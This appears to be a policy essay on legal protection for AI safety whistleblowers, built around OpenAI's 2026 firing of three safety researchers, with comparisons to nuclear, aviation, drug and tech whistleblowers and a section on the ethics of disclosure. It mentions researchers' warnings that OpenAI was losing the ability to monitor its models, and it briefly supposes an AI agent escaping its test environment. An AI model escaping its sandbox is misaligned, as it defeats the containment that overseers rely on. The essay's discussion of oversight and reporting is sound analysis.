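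On 8 October, the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to keep its safety researchers in open dialogue with outsiders. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations, which may be sincere but isn't evidence of why it fired them.

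### What neither side has shown

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, when they did it or which policy they broke. An employer can have good reasons not to discuss a dismissal publicly, such as protecting the privacy of the people it dismissed, but privacy is no reason to refuse Balesni's invitation to write to the three directly with any specific concerns.

The researchers can't easily prove that they kept OpenAI's secrets either. The messages that disappeared might have cleared them or shown that the company was right. Their account also relies partly on memories of short, unpleasant meetings.

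Both sides can cite the researchers' earlier openness. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reproduces a public post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad he was allowed to say so. OpenAI can point out that it tolerated such criticism until a leak inquiry turned up something else. The researchers can answer that the company already knew who its critics were when it started looking for a leaker.

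On the day the news broke, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers", Common Dreams reports. He then led the letter from twenty House Democrats on 29 October. Constantin reports that it contained 11 sets of questions, including ones about what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. The lawmakers asked for answers by 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly. Individual members cannot compel an answer, but House committees, which Democrats will control from January, can issue subpoenas.

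California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack is unlikely to establish why three employees lost their jobs. The Attorney General sued under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so the court can rule on OpenAI's safety practices without deciding that question.

### Two earlier dismissals at OpenAI

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He claims the leak was a pretext and the company told him explicitly that it was firing him over a security memo he had sent to the board. If he could prove the company said this, it would be far stronger evidence than anything the three researchers have described. But thezvi cautioned in 2024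 that this was only Aschenbrenner's side.

He had also declined to sign the 2023 staff letter demanding Sam Altman's return. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* says 95% of employees signed it. OpenAI's leaders could have resented his refusal more than the memo. If they did, whistleblower law would not help him, because refusing to support the chief executive is not a report of danger or wrongdoing.

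In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns, as Sayidali and colleagues recount. She had opposed the release of AI erotica on ChatGPT. The company said it had dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. OpenAI denied that her dismissal was connected to her concerns. The timing is suspicious, but a company that receives a well-founded complaint about an executive has to act on it even if she has recently criticised a product.

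In all these cases, the company's stated reason could be true, and the employee's warning could still have made her managers more eager to act on that reason. Whistleblower law has a test for this situation.

### How an employee proves retaliation

Sarbanes-Oxley and many later US whistleblower statutes divide the burden of proof. The employee first has to show that four things are more likely than not:

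1. She made a protected disclosure, meaning a report whose content and recipient the statute covers.
2. Her employer knew or suspected that she had made it.
3. Her employer then harmed her, for example by dismissing her.
4. Her disclosure was a contributing factor in that decision. It need not have been the main reason.

If the employee succeeds, the employer can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the disclosure. It must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, which means showing it is highly probable.

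Suppose the safety tester reports the skipped test to California's attorney general. Two weeks later her company finds out and fires her, saying that she broke its rules by emailing herself the test log. The timing suggests that her report contributed to the firing. The company then has to show that it would have fired her for the email alone. It would probably lose if it had only warned two colleagues who emailed themselves similar files, but it would probably win if it had fired them both, even if her manager was happy to see her go.

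The Supreme Court confirmed in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) that a whistleblower suing under Sarbanes-Oxley does not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, had told his supervisor that colleagues on the trading desk were pressing him to skew his reports. UBS fired him, and a jury found in his favour. An appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told the jury that it had to find retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, reasoning that the statute already deals with motive by dividing the burden of proof between employee and employer.

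The ruling helps employees because few managers write down that they are punishing someone. But the employee's report must have actually contributed to the employer's decision. In 2025 the appeals court set aside Murray's verdict again, this time because the judge had let the jury rule for him if his report merely tended to affect the decision.

### The October dismissals under the same test

SB 53 divides the burden of proof this way. S. 1792 would too, but it is still a bill, so applying it to the three researchers is hypothetical.

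| What has to be shown | What the researchers could argue | What OpenAI could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Protected disclosure | Korbak and Balesni warned senior people inside the company about monitoring | They were arguing about research policy, and their contact with outsiders has no protection |
| Knowledge | Balesni raised the issue with the chief scientist, an executive and a board member | The people who decided to fire them were looking at a leak |
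| Harm | OpenAI fired them | No real answer |
| Contributing factor | They had warned for months, and OpenAI fired them together without written reasons | It had put up with their criticism until the leak inquiry |
| Same decision anyway | Disappearing messages are common, and OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access | Its investigation found repeated breaches, which it has not made public |

The condition in the first row is the hardest for the researchers to meet. Under SB 53, a warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to see its models' reasoning would have to identify a specific and substantial danger of a catastrophe. Korbak could try to connect the warning to the Hugging Face attack, but he would still have to explain how a similar failure could cause enough deaths or damage to meet the law's threshold. If he reported that OpenAI had failed to do a kind of monitoring it promised in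 its published safety framework, that would be easier to show.

Based on the public facts, Wang has a weaker claim. She signed the petition asking the US government to pace AI development, but a petition about the whole industry doesn't report a specific danger at OpenAI. She would need to show that she had also raised a more concrete concern inside the company.

S. 1792 would make this first step easier because it has no minimum number of deaths. Korbak could argue that OpenAI was failing to respond to a substantial and specific danger, and the Hugging Face attack would be good evidence that the danger was real.

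If the case reached the last row, OpenAI could no longer rely on general phrases like "breach of trust" and would have to produce the messages, the policies and examples of how it had treated other employees who broke those policies. The loss of the messages that disappeared would hurt whichever side needed them to meet its burden of proof, and OpenAI would have the heavier burden.

#### Why talking to METR may decide the case

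Neither law protects reports to outside evaluators, so OpenAI could have fired Korbak for how he communicated with METR without breaking either one. That reason could be OpenAI's best defence in court, even though it sounds the worst in a newspaper. Korbak would have to prove that the company's complaint about METR was an excuse and that his internal warnings contributed to his dismissal.

A lawyer could try to avoid this problem under S. 1792. The bill would protect a report to someone working for the employer who can investigate misconduct, and METR was investigating with OpenAI's permission. But OpenAI could answer that it asked METR to investigate precisely because METR is an independent organisation. The bill's protection for people who help with official investigations probably wouldn't apply, because METR is not a public authority. The lawyer's argument would be even weaker under SB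 53, because a colleague who receives a protected report must also be a covered employee.

An employee who emails the attorney general a two-line warning is much better protected than one who spends a month helping outside auditors understand an attack, even though the second employee may do far more to expose the danger.

### What the numbers on retaliation can show

The best-known figure comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), in which Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. In 82% of cases with a named employee whistleblower, the employee said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

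This is strong evidence that exposing a major fraud often goes badly for the employee, but the figure doesn't measure the overall risk of reporting a problem. The study covered frauds that became public, so it would miss an employee whose manager listened and stopped the fraud early. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 employees report frauds. Companies quietly fix 80 of the frauds without punishing anyone, while the other 20 employees go public and 16 of them suffer for it. A study of public cases would find that 80% of whistleblowers suffered, although only 16% of everyone who reported did. The study could also understate the risk, because it would miss employees whom a company forced out before anyone discovered the fraud. The figure also relies on the employees' own allegations and leaves out those who stayed anonymous.

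The Labor Department's dismissal rate is useful to someone deciding whether to bring a claim, but it doesn't measure how often companies retaliate. The department dismissed over 60% of the early Sarbanes-Oxley complaints, often because the employee worked for a private subsidiary, and in those cases it never had to decide whether the employer had retaliated. Employees with strong claims may also settle, and people who expect to lose may never complain.

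The evidence on retaliation at AI companies consists only of individual cases. Nobody has published a count of insiders who raised safety concerns, so nobody can compare how often they and their colleagues lost their jobs. Dismissing three such insiders in one day at a company with thousands of staff would be remarkable if only ten people had raised similar concerns, but much less so if several hundred had.

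### Careers after a dismissal

A dismissal can harm an employee's career even if her company never mentions her again. Dismissal for mishandling sensitive information is especially damaging for an AI researcher, because every frontier developer has secrets and wants people it can trust with them. Wang wrote that OpenAI staff were hearing "vague rumors" meant to discredit the three. If that is true, the rumours could reach future employers, who would have no way to check them, and the researchers might never get a chance to respond. S. 1792 would ban blacklisting, but an employee would struggle to prove that she was denied a job because of a private conversation.

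Some insiders have done well after falling out with an AI company. Aschenbrenner later founded an investment fund focused on AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned, now leads a non-profit that forecasts AI progress. METR hired Greenblatt even though, according to Balesni, OpenAI's investigators had named him as a suspected leaker.

These careers show that people a developer distrusts can still find work, especially at organisations that value independence from developers. But these people were already well known or had unusually scarce skills. A data worker or a junior security engineer who lost her job after giving a warning would be less likely to find a funder, and journalists would be unlikely to write about her next job.

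### Separating punishment from the chilling effect

Retaliation affects the person who spoke, while a chilling effect discourages her colleagues from speaking, and either can occur without the other. If OpenAI had excellent reasons to fire the three researchers but kept those reasons secret, other staff could still conclude that talking to METR was dangerous. The October dismissals could therefore have harmed safety even if a court ruled them lawful. Conversely, if a company punished an employee unfairly and her colleagues never heard about it, they would have no reason to become quieter.

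The evidence of a chilling effect at OpenAI is testimony, most of it from people in dispute with the company. Korbak says colleagues have told the three that they are afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Two years before the dismissals, Fortune (2024) reported that Kokotajlo had described a "chilling effect" on staff trying to publish research about AI risk. thezvi noticed that current OpenAI staff had not commented on the firings. They may have been frightened, or they may have thought it wrong to discuss a colleague's dismissal without knowing the facts.

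Staff can also keep quiet because they expect nothing to change. The House Democrats' letter, citing The New York Times, says that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that models could ship on time. An employee who heard about that exchange might decide not to raise a concern of her own even if she felt safe from retaliation, so better protection from it would not change her mind.

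Unclear rules make fear worse, because careful employees who don't know what they may disclose will withhold even permitted information. Anthropic has given its staff a clearer rule, telling them to share information with METR's embedded staff except for certain categories, including model architectures. Its employees at least know what they may discuss, though the exception covers the kind of design that worried Balesni and Korbak most.

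OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators on 16 November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they include discussions with its researchers. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of the four, Apollo Research, cannot publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects the company from rumours, but asking OpenAI to confirm a claim could also reveal what an employee had said, which in a small team may be enough to identify her. Wang said she was worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

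The number of reports would be poor evidence of fear of retaliation. If OpenAI staff filed 40 safety reports in one quarter and 20 in the next, they might have become afraid, or the company might have fixed the problems they were reporting. Researchers could instead ask staff in an anonymous survey whether they would tell an evaluator about a skipped test, and if not, whether they fear punishment or think reporting would be useless. They could also survey staff at another developer for comparison. Suppose the share willing to speak fell from 60% to 40% at OpenAI after the dismissals, and from 60% to 55% at Anthropic over the same months. The extra 15-point fall would be reasonable evidence that the dismissals had made staff less willing to speak, provided that nothing else specific to OpenAI explained it and that frightened employees had not ignored the survey.

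AIWI's survey with Coventry University may allow the first comparison like this. It was already recruiting respondents at both companies in June 2026, so AIWI may have answers from before and after the dismissals, if enough people at each company took part.

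## Whistleblowers in nuclear power, aviation, medicines and technology

Nuclear engineers, pilots and drug researchers were reporting hidden dangers long before AI developers existed. Congress and regulators gave each of these industries a different reporting system, and each has existed for decades, long enough to judge how well it works. Technology workers have mostly had to rely on laws written for other groups, as AI employees do now.

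### Nuclear power

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act bars nuclear plants and their contractors from punishing employees who report safety violations to management or to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants. An employee has 180 days to file a retaliation complaint with the Labor Department, twice as long as the federal AI bill would allow. The department can order the company to reinstate the employee. The NRC cannot order reinstatement, but it can fine the plant for retaliating, and it investigates the reported safety problem through its allegation programme.

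The NRC has the engineers to check employees' claims. Its basic inspection programme involves thousands of hours at each reactor, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, and the country has 95 reactors. In 2024 the agency received 261 allegations, most of which contained one to three concerns. The share it substantiated over five years was about 22% for reactors and 47% for other users of nuclear materials, according to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. An employee can therefore expect someone competent to check her claim, but the agency will probably not substantiate it.

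The programme is less impressive on retaliation. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any of the previous year's discrimination complaints, although most of those with enough initial evidence to investigate were still open. Of the complaints in that group that had closed, 83% ended because the employee withdrew.

The NRC also looks for chilling effects at individual plants. If many people at a plant go to the regulator, NRC staff ask whether workers there have become afraid to raise problems with their managers. NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* shows that allegations about the Saint Lucie plant in Florida rose from 4 in 2023 to 21 in 2024, and the agency confirmed that the plant's operations department had a chilled work environment. Saint Lucie had 3 allegations in 2025. That could mean that the department had improved or that people had given up, but outsiders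 can at least see the plant's figure and ask about it. California's annual figures on AI disclosures, by contrast, will be anonymised totals.

#### George Galatis at Millstone

In March 1992, George Galatis, a senior engineer at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, was ordering a part for the system that cools used fuel. He looked up how much heat the system had to handle and found that the safety report did not cover what the plant was doing. Time's 1996 cover story *Nuclear Warriors* reports that Unit 1 was putting 23 million BTUs of heat into a pool that engineers had analysed for 8 million. Christianity Today's *A Cry in the Nuclear Wilderness* adds that workers sometimes began unloading fuel 65 hours after a shutdown, although the rules required them to wait 250. If the cooling failed, the pool could boil and release radioactive steam.

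Galatis wrote to a vice president, Eric DeBarba, in May 1993 and threatened to go to the NRC. DeBarba set up a task force. He thought Galatis's calculations were too cautious and that the plant would have plenty of time to respond if a problem developed. But the outside consultants the company hired to prove Galatis wrong agreed with him.

When Galatis finally took the case to the NRC, he learned that its officials had known about the practice for a decade. The agency said the practice was common, and safe if a plant's cooling system was designed for the heat, but Millstone's was not. A draft NRC inspection report also turned up in the company's files, and the agency's inspector general wanted to know why. Galatis also had reason to doubt that the NRC would protect him. Two dozen Millstone employees had claimed that the company fired or demoted them for raising safety concerns, and the NRC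 had fined the company in two of those cases.

The cover story led to action after the official route had stalled. In October 1996 the NRC ordered Millstone's owner to let an independent party oversee how it handled employees' concerns, and Unit 1 closed permanently in July 1998. The wider effect is less certain. According to a summary by IRE, an association of investigative journalists, a later Time article found that the NRC had become more aggressive but that plants across the country still did not match their approved designs.

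Galatis could prove his point because he could compare the 23 million with a limit of 8 million. The mechanism still failed because the agency responsible for enforcing the limit had become used to plants exceeding it.

### Aviation

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance, descended too early on the way into Dulles Airport and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts, no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

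The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to collect reports of such near misses, but pilots were unlikely to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports and keep the names secret. According to NASA, the FAA reasoned that anonymity would "increase the flow of information". The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976.

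A pilot who lands on the wrong runway can send NASA an account of what happened. An analyst who knows the pilot's branch of aviation removes anything that could identify the pilot. If the account reveals a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. NASA also adds the most useful reports to a public database.

In return, the pilot gets limited immunity. The FAA will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets certain conditions, which NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out in part. She must send the report within 10 days and must not have been found in violation during the previous five years. Her mistake must be inadvertent and must not involve a crime or an accident. According to CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, the FAA also may not use the report itself as evidence against her, though it can still act on what it learns elsewhere.

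The system now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received more than 2.3 million in total. NASA has issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. The system also contributed to the 1981 rule banning unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. NASA concedes that nobody can count any crashes the system has prevented, but half a century of heavy use is good evidence that pilots trust the promise of secrecy.

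Most of these pilots report honest mistakes, often their own, rather than accuse an employer. Immunity from the FAA would not stop an airline from firing someone.

#### AIR21 and the Boeing whistleblowers

Aviation employees who accuse their company of safety violations rely on AIR21, a 2000 statute that protects reports to the employer or the government. The federal AI bill would borrow its 90-day deadline and burden of proof. Congress explicitly extended AIR21 to aircraft manufacturers in 2020, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX.

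John Barnett, a quality manager at Boeing's factory in South Carolina, said that workers building the 787 had fitted substandard parts and left sharp metal shavings near wiring, and that the company had punished him for objecting. Boeing denied both the danger and the retaliation. The FAA confirmed part of his account in a 2017 review, finding that Boeing had lost track of at least 53 defective parts, and ordered the company to correct the problem.

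Despite the confirmation, the Labor Department's investigators rejected Barnett's retaliation complaint. Confirming that the factory had lost parts did not establish that the company had punished him for reporting it. He was still pursuing an appeal when he died by suicide in March 2024, seven years after filing the complaint.

Another Boeing engineer, Sam Salehpour, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2024 that the company had taken shortcuts in joining sections of the 787's body. Boeing disputed this, and the hearing publicized his claim but did not establish whether it was true. A less well-known report that spring had a clearer result. An employee noticed irregularities in the records of a required test where the 787's wings join its body and told his managers. They found that several people had recorded the test as complete without doing it, and Boeing informed the FAA. The agency opened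 an investigation, and Boeing had to inspect aircraft still on the production line.

That case closely resembles the example of the safety tester and the skipped test. The employee did not have to show that a plane would crash, because the test was required and the company was accountable to someone for it.

### Medicines

Drug companies sell much of what they make to government health programmes, so an insider who finds fake test results may have evidence that her company defrauded the government. Under the False Claims Act, she can file a lawsuit under seal, which keeps it secret even from the company, and give her evidence to the Justice Department. If the department takes over the case and recovers money, she normally receives 15% to 25% of it. If the department declines and she wins alone, she receives 25% to 30%. The company can owe three times what the government lost.

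#### Dinesh Thakur and Ranbaxy

Dinesh Thakur managed research information at Ranbaxy, then India's largest drug maker. In 2004 his supervisor asked him to check the data behind the company's applications to sell medicines around the world. Thakur found that Ranbaxy had invented results for many of them. The supervisor took these findings to members of the board, but the company did not fix the problems, and Thakur resigned in 2005.

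He wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that August, at first under a false name, and filed a False Claims Act lawsuit in 2007. The FDA blocked imports of about 30 Ranbaxy drugs in 2008. In May 2013 the company's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to federal crimes, and Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million, of which Thakur received nearly $49 million.

The mechanism worked because FDA inspectors could visit the factories and compare an application with the original records, and because the reward gave Thakur a reason to keep going for eight years with no certainty of success. But patients were taking Ranbaxy's drugs during much of that time. Rewards persuade people to come forward and compensate them for what they lose, but they do not make the authorities act faster.

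#### David Graham and Vioxx

David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, the US drug regulator, studied the medical records of patients who had taken Merck's popular painkiller Vioxx. He concluded in 2004 that high doses greatly increased the risk of heart attacks, and said his superiors pressed him to soften his conclusions. Merck withdrew the drug that September because its own trial had also found a danger, not because of Graham's warning.

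He told the Senate Finance Committee in November that Vioxx had probably caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States, and that the FDA could not protect the country from another such drug. The False Claims Act did not help him because he was criticising scientific judgement, not alleging fraud. He relied on the protections for federal employees and on Congress. Chuck Grassley, who chaired the committee, now sponsors the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

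Graham kept his job. The FDA set up a drug safety board in 2005, and in 2007 Congress let the agency order companies to study drugs already on sale and to change their labels. Merck and FDA officials disputed his estimate, which depended on how he extrapolated from a study to millions of other patients, but other scientists could examine his method. The internal process had failed because the office that approved drugs had more influence than the people who looked for harm afterwards. An AI developer could easily create the same imbalance between its product and safety teams.

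### Technology

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's AI ethics team. In late 2020 Google told Gebru to withdraw a paper about the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. She set conditions for staying. Google treated this as a resignation, but she says the company fired her. Google dismissed Mitchell three months later, accusing her of moving confidential files out of its systems. She had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

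Neither woman had obvious legal recourse. Their paper described the costs and biases of a whole technology and did not report a crime, so most whistleblower statutes would not have covered it. Google changed how it reviewed research and handled departures. The paper still appeared in March 2021. The dispute over Mitchell's files resembles OpenAI's 2026 dispute with three safety researchers. In both cases, the company gave a security reason and outsiders could not inspect the evidence.

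#### Frances Haugen and the case against Meta

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in 2021. She had lawyers, and she filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission alleging that Facebook had misled investors about the harm its products did. She also testified to Congress and gave documents to the Wall Street Journal, which published stories based on them. Whistleblower law covered her disclosures to the commission and Congress much better than those to the newspaper.

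Facebook soon paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram. The SEC has announced no penalty over her complaints, but state attorneys general began investigating Instagram's effects on young people within two months of the articles. Twenty-nine states sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, in 2023.

The case reached a jury in August 2026. Meta had tried to stop one whistleblower from testifying, which the judge called an "obvious" last-minute attempt to remove a strong witness, according to Law360's *Meta Loses 'Hail Mary' Sanctions Bid On Eve Of AGs' Trial*. Arturo Béjar, a former insider, told the court that internal studies had found that young users had harmful experiences far more often than Meta admitted, according to WLRN's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Meta denies the allegations but agreed in the trial's second week to pay $17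 billion over ten years. The judge approved the deal with the suing states the same day, according to Atkins's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* (2026).

About $5.3 billion of the settlement depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting similar safety features and together paying a similar sum, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Meta must also restrict how minors use its apps and accept an independent auditor, who can see internal information and talk to the attorneys general.

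Haugen cannot take sole credit for the settlement, which came five years later, after several other witnesses had come forward. Her documents showed officials that they could demand the research she had described, and consumer law let them act on the difference between that research and Meta's public statements. California's lawsuit over OpenAI's assurances about testing follows the same pattern.

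#### Peiter Zatko at Twitter

Twitter hired Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker, to run its security and dismissed him in January 2022. That July he told the SEC, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that the company had misled them about serious weaknesses, including how many employees could access users' data. Twitter said it had fired him for poor performance and that his account was inaccurate.

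Zatko could cite an FTC order that had required Twitter to protect users' data since 2011. Two months before his complaint, Twitter had paid $150 million for violating that order in another way. Zatko testified to the Senate, and Elon Musk tried unsuccessfully to use the allegations to get out of buying the company. No regulator has publicly penalised Twitter for what Zatko described. Expertise, a binding order and three agencies to receive a complaint evidently do not guarantee a result.

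#### Sarah Wynn-Williams and the price of a sentence

Facebook fired Sarah Wynn-Williams in 2017. In a lawsuit filed in June 2026, she says she reported misconduct to the SEC, the Justice Department and Congress before publishing *Careless People* in March 2025. Her severance agreement banned "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company and required disputes to go to private arbitration.

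Meta went to an emergency arbitrator within days of the book's release. KQED reports that the arbitrator found Meta would probably win its claim under the contract and ordered Wynn-Williams to stop promoting the book. She did not take part in the hearing. The order did not bind her publisher, which said it would continue to support the book, according to Engadget's *Meta is trying to stop a former employee from promoting her book*.

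The two sides disagree about why she signed. Meta says she accepted a payout of $780,000 (Eslinger, 2026, *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*). She says she had to sign to claim back more than $300,000 in business expenses, which Meta never paid, and to keep her health cover while she was ill. Both accounts could be accurate. Meta also says it dismissed her for poor performance and toxic behaviour, and that her book is full of false claims. She says it fired her when an inquiry into alleged sexual harassment by her boss looked inevitable, before she could hand over all her evidence.

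Meta is seeking $50,000 for each breach (Ortutay, 2026, *‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year*). At that rate, sixteen critical remarks would cost her more than the whole payout. In March 2026 the company asked for further sanctions of $1,500 per violation (PPC Land, *Meta faces federal suit over $50,000-per-speech gag on its own whistleblower*). She alleges that Meta's representatives have photographed her at public events where she said nothing about the company. She has asked a federal judge, who heard arguments in August, to cancel the order and the agreement.

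Her allegations are still public despite the order, since the book remains on sale and she testified before Congress four weeks after the arbitrator ruled. But the order has made her an example to other employees. Haugen has spoken freely about the same company for years, and an employee comparing the two would learn to be very careful about signing a severance agreement.

### Five features compared with AI

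| Feature | Strongest example | Closest arrangement for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator with technical staff | The NRC, which inspects every reactor | The EU's AI Office, which can demand documents and access to models |
| Binding standards | Heat limits in a nuclear plant's approved design | Safety frameworks that developers write and California makes them follow |
| Independent recipient | NASA | Support groups and outside evaluators, with no legal right to see records |
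| Rewards | Up to 30% under the False Claims Act | SEC awards, if the company misled investors |
| Immunity for self-reporting | The FAA's waiver of penalties | None for individual employees |

The safety tester would gain most from a regulator with technical staff who could read her test log and demand the rest of the records. The United States has no such agency for AI. Building one would be harder than copying the NRC. A reactor's design stays much the same for decades, so inspectors have time to learn it, but a developer may replace a model within months. The people who understand the newest models also earn several times what a government pays. Technical competence is not enough either, since the NRC understood Millstone's fuel pool and the FDA employed Graham. An AI regulator's staff would also need someone outside the agency to whom they could complain.

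**Binding standards.** Whistleblowers do best when they can identify a numerical limit or a required step that their employer violated. California's SB 53 gives AI employees a similar basis for complaints by requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks. But a nuclear plant that wanted to change its practice officially had to request a licence amendment and go through NRC review and public comment, whereas an AI developer can rewrite its framework and publish its reasons within 30 days.

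AI testers also lack the physics that lets engineers calculate when a pool of water will boil. Nobody can calculate the test score at which a model becomes able to cause a catastrophe. Vioxx is a better comparison, because its danger was a matter of probability and experts disagreed about how great the danger was. But Graham had the records of people who had taken the drug, while the tester is worried about a model that nobody outside the company has used. Rules about procedure, such as which tests to run and who must see the results, are likely to be more useful to her than a limit on how dangerous a model may be.

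An independent body modeled on NASA's aviation reporting system could collect near misses from every AI developer and warn the others, but it would have more trouble keeping its sources secret. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft into the same airports, so a report without names could have come from any of them. Only a few companies train frontier models. A report that one of them had skipped a cyberattack test before a June release would identify the company at once, and perhaps the tester as well. The AI body would have to hold back many details or wait months to share them, when the warning would be less useful.

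Airlines also lose little by telling competitors about a confusing runway, but an AI developer that describes what went wrong might reveal a valuable method or a way to attack its model. The organization receiving AI reports would therefore need secure systems and the authority to decide what to pass on. NASA cannot force anyone to act on its alerts, and an AI version of its reporting system would work best alongside a regulator that could require action.

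**Rewards.** Thakur's $49 million award would tempt even a researcher with a large equity grant, but it came from money recovered for fraud. A dangerous model that has not yet hurt anyone produces no such recovery. A share of today's AI penalties would be too small to tempt that researcher. If California paid insiders 30% of the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53, the tester would receive $300,000, less than a sixth of what the employee in the earlier example expected to lose by speaking.

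Larger fines would solve that problem, but they would also give people a reason to exaggerate if rewards depended on persuading officials that a model was dangerous. Nobody might then believe honest safety researchers. Ranbaxy's case was different because its data were either real or invented, so the Justice Department could tell a good claim from a bad one. It would be safer to pay for proof that a company broke a specific rule or lied about its tests.

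**Immunity for self-reporting** would suit an engineer who set up a test environment badly, found that an AI agent had escaped from it, and feared losing her job if she admitted it. The FAA can offer pilots immunity because it controls the punishment they fear most, the loss of a licence. AI engineers have no licence to lose and fear punishment by their employer instead, so a government promise not to fine them would change little unless the law also stopped the company from dismissing them for an honest mistake that they reported promptly.

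The aviation rule also excludes deliberate violations, so it would not protect a manager who cancelled a promised test to meet a deadline, nor should it. It might help a junior colleague who signed the release form without realising the test was missing, if she came forward within the time allowed. She is the person most likely to have the evidence, and at present she has good reason to withhold it.

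## When whistleblowing about AI risk is morally justified

Even with immunity, the junior colleague who signed the release form would have to decide whether she ought to report the missing test. The law can't settle that for her, because an employee may have a moral duty to disclose a danger that no statute covers, or a legal right to disclose something she should keep to herself. The standard approach in business ethics is to consider how much harm her disclosure would prevent. The best-known alternative is to consider whether staying silent would make her complicit in a wrong.

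### De George's five conditions

Richard De George, a business ethicist, wrote his test for engineers who learn that their company's product is unsafe. In the wording that Lee (2006) reproduces in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, an engineer may go public if:

1. the product will do "serious and considerable" harm
2. she has told her superiors about her concern
3. her immediate superiors have not satisfied her, and she has exhausted the company's other channels, including the board

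For her to have a duty to go public, two more conditions must hold:

4. she has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right and the company's policy is wrong
5. there is strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm

De George requires more for whistleblowing to be a duty than for it to be permissible, partly because whistleblowers lose so much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* gives the example of Tyler Shultz, who reported the blood-testing company Theranos to a regulator. Theranos's lawyers then hounded him and his family, which cost them hundreds of thousands of dollars. In De George's view, nobody has to accept such losses for a warning that will probably fail.

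Not everyone distinguishes between when whistleblowing is permissible and when it is obligatory. Bouville's *Whistle-blowing and morality* (2008) quotes an engineering ethics textbook's claim that the conditions that permit whistleblowing also make it obligatory. If so, an employee who met those conditions could not justifiably stay silent because the personal consequences were too severe.

Small differences in how the conditions are worded also matter a great deal for AI. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* softens the fifth condition, requiring only that disclosure "(probably)" prevent the harm at reasonable cost. The Ethics Centre requires the danger itself to be "serious and likely", but an AI insider can rarely show that a catastrophe is likely, let alone certain.

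### Davis's objections and the complicity test

The philosopher Michael Davis thinks the standard theory doesn't fit what whistleblowers actually do. Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, describes a "flood of exceptions". He groups his objections into three paradoxes:

- **Burden.** The theory rests on a duty to prevent serious harm when this costs little, as Ethics Sage summarises it, but whistleblowing usually costs a lot.
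- **Missing harm.** Some whistleblowers expose deception that would not have injured anyone.
- **Failure.** Many do not prevent the harm they report.

Davis's main example is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather. Boisjoly testified to a presidential commission after the shuttle broke apart, killing its crew. His testimony could not save them, yet people regard him as a model whistleblower. Defenders of the standard theory reply that Davis has misunderstood the theory and misread cases like this one. They have a point about Boisjoly, since his testimony could still help prevent the next accident.

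According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davis thinks an employee must blow the whistle if she believes that her firm is doing something seriously wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she publicly reveals what she knows. He does not require her to show that speaking out will stop the wrongdoing, because its purpose is to end her complicity.

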